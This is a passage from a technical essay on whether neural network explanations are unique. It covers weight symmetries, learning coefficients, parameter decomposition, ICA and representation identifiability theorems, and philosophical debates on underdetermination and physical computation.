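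Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common each case is by drawing 5,000 random weight settings for each of several architectures. At depth 4, the share that showed no sign of hidden symmetries rose from 25% at width 5 to 66% at width 15. At depth 6, the shares at those widths were only 1% and 5%. These networks were tiny and untrained, so the percentages are weak evidence about language models. Checking a network one piece at a time may not show whether the whole is identifiable. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but their composition isn't.

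### What the symmetries mean for a network with known weights

The symmetries between equivalent weight settings show which parts of an explanation depend only on how someone happened to write the weights down. They do not multiply the explanations of a network, because interpretability researchers can read the weights it actually has.

For example, the earlier interpretation of the XOR network could treat "A and B" as true whenever h2's activation is above 0.5. If h2 is rescaled with c = 0.4, its activation is 0.4 when both inputs are true, so the rule wrongly treats "A and B" as false. The algorithm hasn't changed, so the cut-off was an artefact of h2's scale. A rule based on h2's contribution to the output would still work, because its activation times its output weight is still −1.

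The same reasoning applies to attention. Changing M can alter whether the third coordinate of a head's query encodes gender, but not whether the head attends from a pronoun to a name. A researcher should therefore restate the claim about the coordinate in terms of the product W_QW_Kᵀ.

This removes trivial differences between explanations but leaves the serious ones. Two accounts of the XOR network had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, one using "OR and not AND" and the other using two copies of XOR. Both remain correct after any reordering or rescaling if their mappings change to match.

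### Flat directions that change the circuit

A network can also have freedom that exists only on the inputs it receives. On all four inputs to the XOR network, h1 = 2·h2 + h3 + h4. Adding any multiple t of this equation to the output therefore changes nothing:

output = (0.5 + t)·h1 − (1 + 2t)·h2 + (0.5 − t)·h3 + (0.5 − t)·h4

The original network has t = 0. At t = 0.5, the output is h1 − 2·h2, and h3 and h4 have no effect on it. At t = −0.5, the output is h3 + h4, and h1 and h2 have no effect. The weights can change continuously from one circuit to the other while every answer stays exactly right.

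The effect of deleting h1 depends on t: it ruins the network at t = 0.5 and has no effect at t = −0.5. The two networks also give different outputs on inputs other than 0 and 1. If A and B are both 0.5, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes a similar freedom in a network's first layer, whose weights can change along any direction in which the input data never varies.

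An explanation should still hold when neurons are reordered or rescaled, but it doesn't need to hold under every change that keeps the loss the same, because some of those changes replace the mechanism it describes.

### The learning coefficient

A direction is flat if the weights can move along it without raising the loss. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures how much of this freedom the weights have near a solution. The model y = abx shows why counting flat directions isn't enough. Suppose the right answer is always 0 and x² averages 1, so the mean squared error is a²b². The loss is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, and these settings form a cross. From the centre, either parameter can change alone without raising the loss, but changing both raises it. The curvature at the centre is zero in every direction, so someone who used curvature to count flat directions would wrongly conclude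 that neither parameter matters.

The learning coefficient λ instead measures how fast the region of low loss shrinks. If V(ε) is the volume of settings with a loss below ε, then

λ = lim (ε → 0) of ε × d/dε log V(ε)

If V is proportional to ε^λ, this formula returns λ. The table compares three losses, with a and b both between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Settings with zero loss | Area with loss below 0.01 | Area with loss below 0.0001 | λ |
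|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | a point | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| a² | a line | 0.40 | 0.040 | 1/2 |
| a²b² | a cross | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1/2 |

Doubling λ gives an effective number of parameters, which is 2 for the first loss and 1 for the others. The cross's area, 4√ε × (1 + ln(1/√ε)), includes a logarithmic factor that makes it shrink slightly more slowly than the line's, but this doesn't affect the limit. If the right answer were 2x, the zero-loss settings would lie on the curve ab = 2, and λ would again be 1/2. Moving along this curve multiplies a by c and divides b by c, as rescaling a ReLU neuron does.

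Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the freedom to change a network's weights without changing its function hides the network's structure. They adapt λ by measuring how far the outputs move from the original network's, and by keeping ε above zero so that nearly identical functions count as the same.

The effective number of parameters then depends on ε. With a loss of 0.01w² + w⁴, the first term dominates when the loss is far below 0.0002, and w counts as one parameter. At much larger losses the second term dominates, and w counts as half a parameter. Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of ε an open problem and suggest basing it on the research question.

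### New axes from degeneracy

"Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies three things that let a network's weights change without changing its output: linear dependence among activations (as in the XOR example), linear dependence among gradients, and ReLU neurons that switch on for the same inputs. To remove the first two, the paper proposes the interaction basis, a new set of axes for each layer's activations. It drops directions in which the activations never vary and directions that don't affect the output, then orders the rest by their effect on the output.

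These axes stay the same, apart from their signs, under any invertible linear change to a layer's activations with a matching change to the next weights, unless several directions have exactly equal effects. This is much closer to a unique set of variables than sparse autoencoders provide. However, in the XOR network, the hidden layer affects the output only through one weighted sum, so the interaction basis would keep a single variable, the output itself. That variable would be the same for every value of t, so it couldn't reveal which pair of neurons computes XOR.

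*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tests a version that ranks directions by their effect on the next layer. It compares this version with principal component analysis (PCA), which chooses axes by how much the activations vary.

- In five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, the new basis needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer every time, but across the MLP layer in only three models. Its features weren't consistently easier to interpret.
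- In small image classifiers, it needed fewer connections in every layer. It also isolated a direction that separated animals from vehicles. Setting this direction to its average value for the image's true category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.
- In GPT-2 small, its features were no easier to interpret than PCA's. Both bases allowed the researchers to remove 80% to 95% of the interactions for a loss increase of 0.1, with only a slight and noisy advantage for the new one.

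They concluded that the method in its current form doesn't work for large language models. One likely reason is that a basis can't have more axes than the layer has dimensions, but a language model may represent more features than that by letting them overlap. The result also shows that a nearly unique description can still be a poor explanation.

### Splitting the weights into components

Another approach is to decompose the weights themselves. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about a toy network, gives one reason to try this. It swaps activations between inputs, both inside and outside candidate circuits. These tests picked out one best set of nodes but couldn't distinguish between the different sets of edges connecting them.

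*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for splitting a network's weights into components that sum to the original weights. The method aims to make the components as simple as possible and to need only a few of them for each input. In toy models with known mechanisms, it recovered overlapping features, separated compressed computations and found representations spread across layers.

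The sum alone doesn't determine the components. For example, the matrix that leaves a pair of numbers unchanged can be split in two ways:

[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½]

For the input (1, 0), the first split needs one component and the second needs both. A rule that prefers fewer components selects the first split if the network receives only (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second if it receives only (1, 1) and (1, −1). If inputs come equally from all directions, the rule favors neither split.

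The original method used gradients to estimate which components mattered, but such estimates are often poor. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead ablates random combinations of the components classed as unimportant for an input and checks that the output stays the same. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds a search for the most damaging combinations. Because the output must stay the same under every combination, two components can't be classed as unimportant just because they cancel each other.

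They applied this to a language model with 67 million parameters, splitting its weight matrices into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. With random ablations of the other pieces, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, which the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. When a search looked for damaging combinations of ablations, the decomposition held up fairly well against 20 steps but failed badly against 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but the pieces don't yet meet the strict form of their own requirement.

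The pieces can also span several attention heads, which are usual units of a circuit. In the attention layer studied most closely, every query and key piece involved more than one head, and one pair seemed to direct attention to recent tokens through several heads. A circuit with whole heads as nodes could describe the same behaviour but would divide this mechanism among several nodes. The strength of the interaction between a query piece and a key piece doesn't depend on M, so it is suitable for use in an explanation.

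Some evidence suggests that the decomposition is less arbitrary than a feature dictionary. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. However, two decompositions with the same number of pieces can still divide the weights differently.

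The result also depends on the penalties. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network with 64 small circuits, in which groups of eight can merge into single pieces. Only one circuit is active at a time, so a penalty on the number of active pieces doesn't favour separating the merged circuits. They added a penalty on how often each piece is active, which favours the 64 separate circuits, but they aren't confident that this penalty is the best choice.

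This extra penalty wouldn't determine which of two redundant components the method treats as important. In the toy network where C1 and C2 can each produce the answer alone, the method could treat C1 as important and C2 as removable, or the reverse. Either way, every permitted ablation would leave the answer intact, and treating both as important would incur a larger penalty. A researcher who looked only at the important pieces would then find just one of the network's two mechanisms.

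## Identifiability theorems for learned representations

A weight matrix or an activation can be split into parts in many ways. Statisticians have long studied a similar problem, called independent component analysis (ICA), in which we try to recover hidden variables when we observe only mixtures of them. They have proved which assumptions make the solution unique, and related theorems apply to the last layer of a language model.

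### Separating mixed sources

Suppose two people talk in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, so the recordings x and the voices s satisfy x = As, where A is an unknown 2×2 matrix. ICA estimates both A and s from the recordings alone, assuming the voices are statistically independent. It can't recover the voices' order or volume, because the recordings stay the same if we swap the voices along with their weights, or double a voice and halve its weights.

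ICA cannot separate the two voices if both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Two independent Gaussians with variance 1 have a joint density proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2). This depends only on the distance from the origin, so any rotation leaves it unchanged. For example, (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. No one can tell from the recordings, however long, whether these or s₁ and s₂ are the real voices.

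Other distributions don't have this symmetry. Suppose each source is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that the pairs (s₁, s₂) form the corners of a square. After the same rotation, the first variable is √2, 0 or −√2, and whenever it is √2 the second must be 0. The rotated variables are therefore dependent, so ICA can rule them out as the sources. In 1994, Pierre Comon proved more generally that if A is invertible and at most one source is Gaussian, the sources are unique up to order and scale.

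That result doesn't hold if the mixture can be nonlinear. For example, two independent standard Gaussians can be transformed by rotating each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. Their joint density is constant on each circle around the origin, so the new variables are also independent standard Gaussians. The same problem arises with non-Gaussian sources, because a nonlinear function can first transform any continuous source into a Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear ICA always has many solutions of this kind. Locatello and colleagues proved a similar theorem in 2019 for methods that try to learn separate factors, such as colour and shape, from unlabelled data.

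### Extra information that restores uniqueness

A second set of recordings can make the sources identifiable in the Gaussian case. Suppose both voices have variance 1 in the morning, and in the afternoon the first has variance 4 while the second voice's variance and the microphone positions stay the same. The rotated variables (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 are independent in the morning but have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the afternoon. Only the original voices, up to order and scale, are independent at both times.

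Khemakhem and colleagues extended this idea to nonlinear mixtures in 2020. They assume that the sources are independent given an observed auxiliary variable, such as time or a class label, and that the sources' distributions change with it in enough different ways. If each of n sources is Gaussian and both its mean and its variance change, 2n + 1 suitably different values of the auxiliary variable are enough to determine the sources up to order and a separate transformation of each one.

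Hidden variables that cause one another are not independent, so causal representation learning has to use other information to identify them. It typically needs data from several interventions on the hidden variables, and then recovers them up to order and scale (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*). Morioka and Hyvärinen (2024) showed that interventions are not always necessary, with a theorem that instead assumes the observed variables fall into known groups, each produced by its own hidden variables.

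For a language model, an intervention here means changing one concept in the text, not ablating a neuron. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. In theory, the method recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it can't separate them. To isolate sentiment, a researcher therefore needs pairs in which sentiment changes and topic stays the same.

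### Language models with equal outputs

A language model's last step allows a uniqueness theorem without any assumptions about hidden causes. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x) with M coordinates, and it stores another vector g(y) for each possible next token y. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the token's logit, so the probability of y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

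where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, asked what follows if another model, with vectors f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities. Their argument has four steps:

1. Divide the probability of token A by that of token B. The sum cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is f(x)·(g(A) − g(B)).
2. The two models have the same ratios, so f(x)·(g(A) − g(B)) = f′(x)·(g′(A) − g′(B)).
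3. Choose M pairs of tokens and put the differences into the columns of two matrices, L and L′. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x).

The matrix in the last step doesn't depend on x, so a single linear map converts one model's representations into the other's for every text.

For example, let M = 2, with g(A) = (1, 0), g(B) = (0, 1) and g(C) = (0, 0). If f(x) = (2, 1), the logits are 2, 1 and 0. A second model with g′(A) = (1, −1), g′(B) = (0, 1), g′(C) = (0, 0) and f′(x) = (3, 1) has the same logits. Changing (u, v) to (u + v, v) converts f(x) into f′(x) for this text and for any other on which the models agree.

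The argument needs token vectors that differ in enough directions, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This requires at least M + 1 tokens, where M is the number of coordinates in each vector. GPT-2 small has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and 768 coordinates, but an image classifier with ten classes and a 50-dimensional last layer has too few classes.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops this condition and also allows the two models to have different numbers of coordinates. Equal outputs then determine, up to an invertible linear map, only the part of f(x) that affects the dot products. For example, if the third coordinate of every g(y) is 0, the third coordinate of f(x) can be any function of the text without changing any probabilities.

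### Findings that survive a linear map

A linear probe on the first model has an equivalent on the second, because its weights can be adjusted to compensate for the map. In the example, a probe that outputs yes when u is above 1.5 becomes one that outputs yes when u′ − v′ is above 1.5, and the two always agree. The map does not preserve angles, however. The representations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular in the first model, but they become (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the second, which are 45 degrees apart.

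| Finding about the last layer | True of every equivalent model, if the diversity condition holds? |
|---|---|
| A linear probe can read off a property | Yes, with converted weights |
| Two differences between representations are parallel | Yes |
| Adding a certain vector favours a certain answer | Yes, with a converted vector |
| A single neuron tracks a property | No |
| Two directions are perpendicular or similar | No |
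| A property lies along the direction of greatest variation | No |

The findings in the last three rows can still be true of a particular network, because a researcher can look up its activations, but they don't hold for every network with the same outputs.

The linear map between two equivalent models' representations only partly preserves sparse features. If a representation in one model is exactly a sum of a few dictionary directions, the map takes it to a sum of the mapped directions, with the same features active. But a sparse autoencoder's squared error and unit-length directions both depend on lengths, which the map changes. Training sparse autoencoders on the two models could therefore give dictionaries that don't correspond.

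The title *All or None* refers to properties shared by either all equivalent models or none of them. One example appends the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text. If a linear function of the text's representation gives the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no", the same is true in every equivalent model. Without the diversity condition, this holds only if the property depends on the part of the representation that affects the outputs.

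The theorem doesn't explain all the regularities found in real models. Marconato and colleagues point out that plots along the directions of greatest variation often show parallel differences. For example, the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest". If the diversity condition fails, an equivalent model could have distortions large enough to hide this pattern. They suggest that the condition may hold in practice, or that the architecture and training favour some equivalent models over others.

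Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds linear maps that make two sets of vectors as correlated as possible and gives a score of 1 if one set is an exact linear map of the other. The last layers matched better than three earlier layers. This fits the theorem but is weak evidence for it, because the four models have different widths and give different probabilities. The last layer is also closest to the outputs that all four models learned to predict, so it might match best even without the theorem.

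### Nearly equal outputs

Separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs, so the theorem matters in practice only if nearly equal outputs give nearly equivalent representations. Researchers usually measure how close the outputs are by the KL divergence, which is the difference between two models' log-probabilities, averaged over outputs drawn from one of the models.

Two models can have a small KL divergence and still disagree greatly about unlikely tokens. Suppose one model gives two wrong tokens probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, and another model swaps these probabilities. The KL divergence is about 0.000007, but the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which the proof uses, changes from 6.9 to −6.9.

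*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a general proof that two models can have almost identical outputs while their representations have almost no linear relation. The proof constructs two models that agree on the most likely answer but arrange the wrong answers differently around it. Making the output vectors longer makes both models more confident without changing their representations. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between their outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the canonical correlation between their representations stayed at 0.001 or below.

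Their example from trained networks is less convincing. Two image classifiers had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses. The classifiers' outputs were not close (the KL divergence was about 1.1), and the researchers had limited the representations to two dimensions. The example supports only the weaker claim that equal performance doesn't guarantee similar representations. In a separate test on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, in line with Roeder and colleagues' findings.

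The differences between two models' logits are a better measure. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that if the average squared distance d² between the logits is small, the representations must be close to linearly related:

canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ)

Here μ measures how much the logits vary in the direction where they vary least, among the M available directions. A small KL divergence also limits d² if no token's probability is below some value τ, but only to 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. If τ is one in a million, a KL divergence of 0.0001 guarantees that d² is below about 76,000, which is too loose a bound to be useful.

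This matters for distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. The 2026 study trained teachers to recognize 33 kinds of bird and 33 attributes, such as crest colour. The students learned only from the teachers' outputs for the kinds of bird. The researchers then tested whether a linear classifier could predict the attributes from the last layer.

| Network | Accuracy on the kind of bird | Accuracy on attributes | Canonical correlation with the teacher |
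|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |

Guessing would identify about 3% of the attributes. The student trained on KL divergence matched the teacher's accuracy on the birds but lost nearly all the linearly readable information about their attributes. A researcher can therefore safely reuse a linear probe between models with exactly equal outputs, but should test it again on a distilled copy. Nielsen and colleagues haven't yet repeated the experiment on language models, where the far larger number of possible outputs may change the result.

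### When a sparse dictionary is unique

An SAE relies on sparsity where ICA relies on independence. Suppose each activation is exactly x = Da, where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions and at most k entries of a are nonzero. If two different vectors a gave the same x, subtracting one from the other would give the nonzero coefficients of at most 2k directions that sum to zero. So if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, each activation has only one sparse description in terms of D. Directions chosen at random in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, meet this condition for k up to 384.

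A stricter condition guarantees that standard algorithms, including those that minimize an L1 penalty, will find the description. If c is the highest cosine similarity between any two directions, ignoring signs, the number of active features, k, must be less than (1 + 1/c)/2. With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, c can't be lower than about 0.035, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active features. The SAEs of this size that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 had 32 to 80 active features. Recovery may still succeed beyond the limit.

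All of this assumes that D is known, but an SAE has to learn it. In 2006, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved that D is unique up to the order and scale of its directions if the data are exactly sparse, every 2k directions are independent, and every combination of k features occurs in at least k + 1 sufficiently varied examples. The last condition requires at least 3 × 190 = 570 examples for 20 features with two active at a time, and more than 10¹¹⁰ for 32,768 features with 32 active. Later theorems need far fewer examples, but they assume that the active features are chosen more or less at random.

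Real activations probably don't meet these conditions:

- They are not exactly sparse, at least in the dictionaries found so far, which leave part of the variance unexplained.
- Features don't occur in random combinations. A text about Einstein is usually also about science, and many combinations never occur at all.
- Some structures, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, are not sums of a few fixed directions.

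In the earlier example of coloured shapes, two dictionaries fit equally well because colour and shape always had the same strength. If the two strengths had varied independently, only the dictionary with separate features for colour and shape could have reconstructed every input using four features, with two active at a time.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing them removes the guarantee of uniqueness but doesn't prove that several dictionaries fit equally well. The evidence that dictionaries differ comes from retraining SAEs with new seeds. Even if the conditions held, the guarantee would apply only to the best solution, which training may not find.

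### Hidden variables and circuits

None of these theorems identifies a circuit. The result for language models treats f as a black box, so the two models can have different architectures and any number of layers. Even if their last layers were identical, the models could compute the representation in completely different ways, much as the XOR network could switch from one pair of neurons to the other without changing its answers. Extending the theorem to earlier layers would at least constrain how the models compute the representation, but Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of intermediate layers as an open problem.

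ICA's independence assumption also doesn't suit the variables of an algorithm. A network that adds three numbers may compute x + y as an intermediate step, and that sum depends entirely on x and y. A method that looks for independent variables would have no basis for treating the sum as a separate variable. Causal representation learning allows hidden variables to depend on one another, but its theorems concern the process that generated the data, which may differ from how the network processes the data.

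*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes underspecification from overdetermination, which helps explain the gap. Probes and SAEs suffer mainly from underspecification, where many descriptions fit the same observations. Circuit searches and ablations suffer mainly from overdetermination, another name for genuine degeneracy. The assumptions of independence and sparsity reduce underspecification by restricting the permitted descriptions. Overdetermination calls for more targeted interventions on the network. If a network computes XOR twice, it would still contain both copies even if a theorem identified every one of its variables.

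## Whether interpretability needs a single explanation

No theorem guarantees that a network has only one correct circuit, and researchers who look for several often find them. Whether this is a problem depends on what people want from an explanation. Philosophers have long argued about similar cases, in which several scientific theories fit the same evidence or one physical object fits several descriptions of what it computes.

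### Theories that fit the same evidence

Evidence underdetermines a theory if it fits other theories as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

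A receipt would settle that question, so the underdetermination is transient. Underdetermination is permanent when no possible evidence could resolve it. For example, Newton's laws give the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so no experiment could show which is true.

The XOR network worked through by hand earlier contains a clear example of a transient tie. "OR and not AND" and "OR XOR AND" fitted one pair of neurons equally well until an interchange intervention distinguished them. The two accounts of all four neurons, "OR and not AND" and two copies of XOR, are closer to a permanent tie, because both pass every interchange intervention on their own variables. But this network, unlike the velocity of the universe, is fully observable, and the only open question is which grouping of the neurons to call its algorithm.

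A common response to Newton's case is to make no claim about the universe's velocity, since his theory implies that nobody could have evidence for any particular velocity. A researcher could likewise keep the network's formulas and make no claim about its algorithm. That would mean giving up more, because the algorithm is the part people can follow.

Many philosophers see no reason to doubt a theory until somebody produces an actual rival. *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (Norton, 2003) argues that the claim that evidence always underdetermines theory is little more than speculation. This defence of a single explanation doesn't help with small networks, because exhaustive searches have found rival explanations for them. It has more force for a language model in which one circuit has passed strict tests and nobody has found another.

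The philosopher Kyle Stanford replies that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the available evidence already supported and that later replaced their own. Research on the networks that combine permutations is a small example. In 2023, two groups published rival accounts of the algorithm these networks use, and a third account in 2024 explained features of the weights that neither had.

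Failed tests can also be ambiguous. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists always test a hypothesis together with other assumptions, so a wrong prediction doesn't show which of them is false. When the Mid-point Distance algorithm reached an IIA of only 70% in Alpaca, the model might not have been using that algorithm, or the researchers might have searched the wrong layers or failed to find the right directions.

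### Two versions of classical mechanics

Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Take a mass m on a spring with stiffness k. The Lagrangian version describes it by its position x and velocity v:

L = ½mv² − ½kx²

The rule d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x then gives m × acceleration = −kx. The Hamiltonian version uses position and momentum p:

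H = p²/2m + ½kx²

Its two rules are dx/dt = ∂H/∂p = p/m and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x = −kx. Together they also give m × acceleration = −kx.

The formula H = pv − L converts between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics whenever each momentum corresponds to exactly one velocity, so the two may be a single theory in different notation, though philosophers of physics disagree about this. The comparison with the XOR network is limited because its two accounts cannot be converted back and forth. If both copies of XOR are 0, the inputs could be both true or both false, so the copies do not determine the values of OR and AND.

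A closer parallel may be the philosopher John Earman's example of two theories of Newtonian gravity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses. One treats gravity as a field, and the other replaces the field with curvature in spacetime. They make the same predictions but differ on what exists.

### What a physical object computes

According to the simple mapping account, an object performs a computation whenever someone can match its physical states to the computation's states so that the two sequences agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) describes how Hilary Putnam and John Searle used this account to argue that almost any object implements almost any computation.

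In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's argument using a machine that alternates between states A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, so its states from 12:00 to 12:07 form seven separate groups, s1 to s7, one for each minute. If A stands for "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B stands for "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA. The same method works for any machine that takes no inputs.

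Chalmers replies that a real implementation also has to behave correctly in circumstances that didn't arise. Whenever the object is in a state that stands for A, it must then enter one that stands for B. The rock fails because slightly different weather could have sent it into some other state. The match also leaves out any machine states that didn't occur during those seven minutes.

Chalmers then shows that this requirement is too weak for machines without inputs. An object can meet the requirement if it contains a clock, which reliably passes through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. If the run with the dial at 1 never reaches some of the machine's states, we can match those states to runs with the dial at 2, 3 and so on. The match covers every state of the machine, and the clock makes every transition reliable.

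Philosophers have therefore proposed further restrictions:

- Chalmers requires separate parts of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the object.
- Peter Godfrey-Smith requires the physical states that stand for one computational state to resemble each other.
- Jack Copeland rejects matches that someone can construct only after working out the computation, because the object then does none of the work.

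In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) still defends the weaker claim that every open system implements the sequence of states a program goes through in one run over a limited time. Even if this is right, it doesn't undermine mechanistic explanations that pass interchange intervention tests, which show what the network would do if its internal states were different.

Copeland's objection applies to some alignment methods. If nothing restricts the map from activations to variables, the map itself can perform the computation, so these methods can find an algorithm even in a random network. Requiring each variable to correspond to a direction in activation space rules out many of these maps.

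### A device that computes both AND and OR

Restrictions like these stop a rock from computing everything, but Shagrir argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that they still allow one system to implement several complex machines at once.

His best-known example is a device with two inputs and one output, each of which can have a low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

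| Input voltages | Output voltage | Only high counts as 1 | Medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The device computes AND if only high voltages count as 1, and OR if medium voltages also count as 1. Both readings hold for every possible input and group neighbouring voltages together, so the replies to Putnam don't rule out either.

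In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) argues that what the device computes depends partly on what its states represent. He also considers the objection that the device's surroundings could determine what it computes without appeal to representation. For example, if the output powers a lamp that lights only at high voltage, the lamp depends on AND.

A neuron in the XOR network has the same ambiguity. The activation of h1 = ReLU(A + B) is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. With a cut-off of 0.5 it means "A or B", and with a cut-off of 1.5 it means "A and B". We can't settle which reading is right from h1 alone, but we can by also considering its partner, h2. If both neurons mean "A and B", both are false on (0, 0) and on (1, 0), yet the network outputs 0 on the first input and 1 on the second. No logic gate can give different outputs for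 the same pair of labels, so only "A or B" works for h1.

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to report all the levels. The rule for three voltages implies both the AND reading and the OR reading, and they don't conflict. But this makes the explanation longer, and a researcher who kept every level in a large network would simplify very little.

### Four positions on uniqueness

One view is that understanding a network requires a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues link this view to people's preference for coherent explanations and definite conclusions. That preference explains why researchers expect uniqueness, but it doesn't justify the expectation. A better argument is that a mechanistic explanation should show how a particular network produces its answers, and someone with two incompatible accounts doesn't yet know this. The main problem with this argument is that every explanation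 people can follow leaves something out. The XOR network has one complete description, its formulas, but it may not have a single best summary.

**Prediction and control are enough.** The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds a related view, that science aims to find theories that are right about everything observable, and that accepting such a theory doesn't require believing the rest of it. In the dispute over subspace patching, Wu, Geiger and colleagues similarly defended their explanations partly by arguing that they support prediction and manipulation. If several explanations pass the same tests, an engineer can use whichever is most convenient.

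Explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree on the next one. Van Fraassen's critics make the same point about scientific theories, and he answers that trusting a theory's predictions is still less risky than believing the whole theory. That is true, but the remaining risk in trusting an explanation's predictions about a network depends on how closely future inputs and edits resemble the tested ones.

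An account can also be preferable because it shows how to control the network. For example, only one of the two accounts of the XOR network shows that fixing a single neuron is enough to make the network always answer 0.

Different explanations answer different questions. In *Scientific Pluralism* (2006), Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and Kenneth Waters argue that some phenomena may need several accounts that can't be combined into one. Angela Potochnik adds that scientists deliberately simplify, and that the best simplification depends on which causal pattern they want to understand. These arguments are convincing when the questions differ, as they can when one account describes attention heads and a finer one describes neurons.

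Pluralism is much less convincing for the 159 mappings that Méloux and colleagues found in one XOR network, because they had fixed both the goal and the kind of simplification. A pluralist could say that "Which algorithm does the network use?" is still too vague, but then someone has to find a more precise question that separates the mappings.

One option is to believe only what all valid explanations share. If at least one valid explanation is true, any claim that all of them imply must also be true, so a researcher can believe it without knowing which explanation is right. This works well when the explanations have a lot in common, but the XOR network's two minimal circuits, {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}, share no neurons. A list of shared components would be empty and would omit the fact that the network has two ways to compute the answer.

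More flexible statements avoid this problem, such as "every sufficient circuit in the network contains at least one of those two pairs." However, the shared claims are only as reliable as the list of explanations. A false claim can look certain if the list is missing an explanation, and wrongly accepting one can remove a true claim.

The fourth position seems the best guide to what to believe about a network's mechanism, but it is stricter than many uses require. For example, someone who only wants to change an answer just needs an edit that reliably works, while anyone who claims to have found every component involved has to rule out the alternatives.

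### When having several mechanisms is the finding

Biologists often count the discovery of several mechanisms for one function as a finding in itself. In 2001, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally defined degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. They distinguished it from redundancy, in which the elements are identical, and argued that it occurs at every level of biological organization.

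The genetic code is a standard example. Cells build proteins from amino acids, and each three-letter "word" in a gene specifies one of them. Six words specify leucine, and it would make no sense to ask which is the real one, because the correct answer is the whole list. The list also explains why some mutations are harmless. Four of the words begin with CU, and changing the third letter of any of these still gives leucine.

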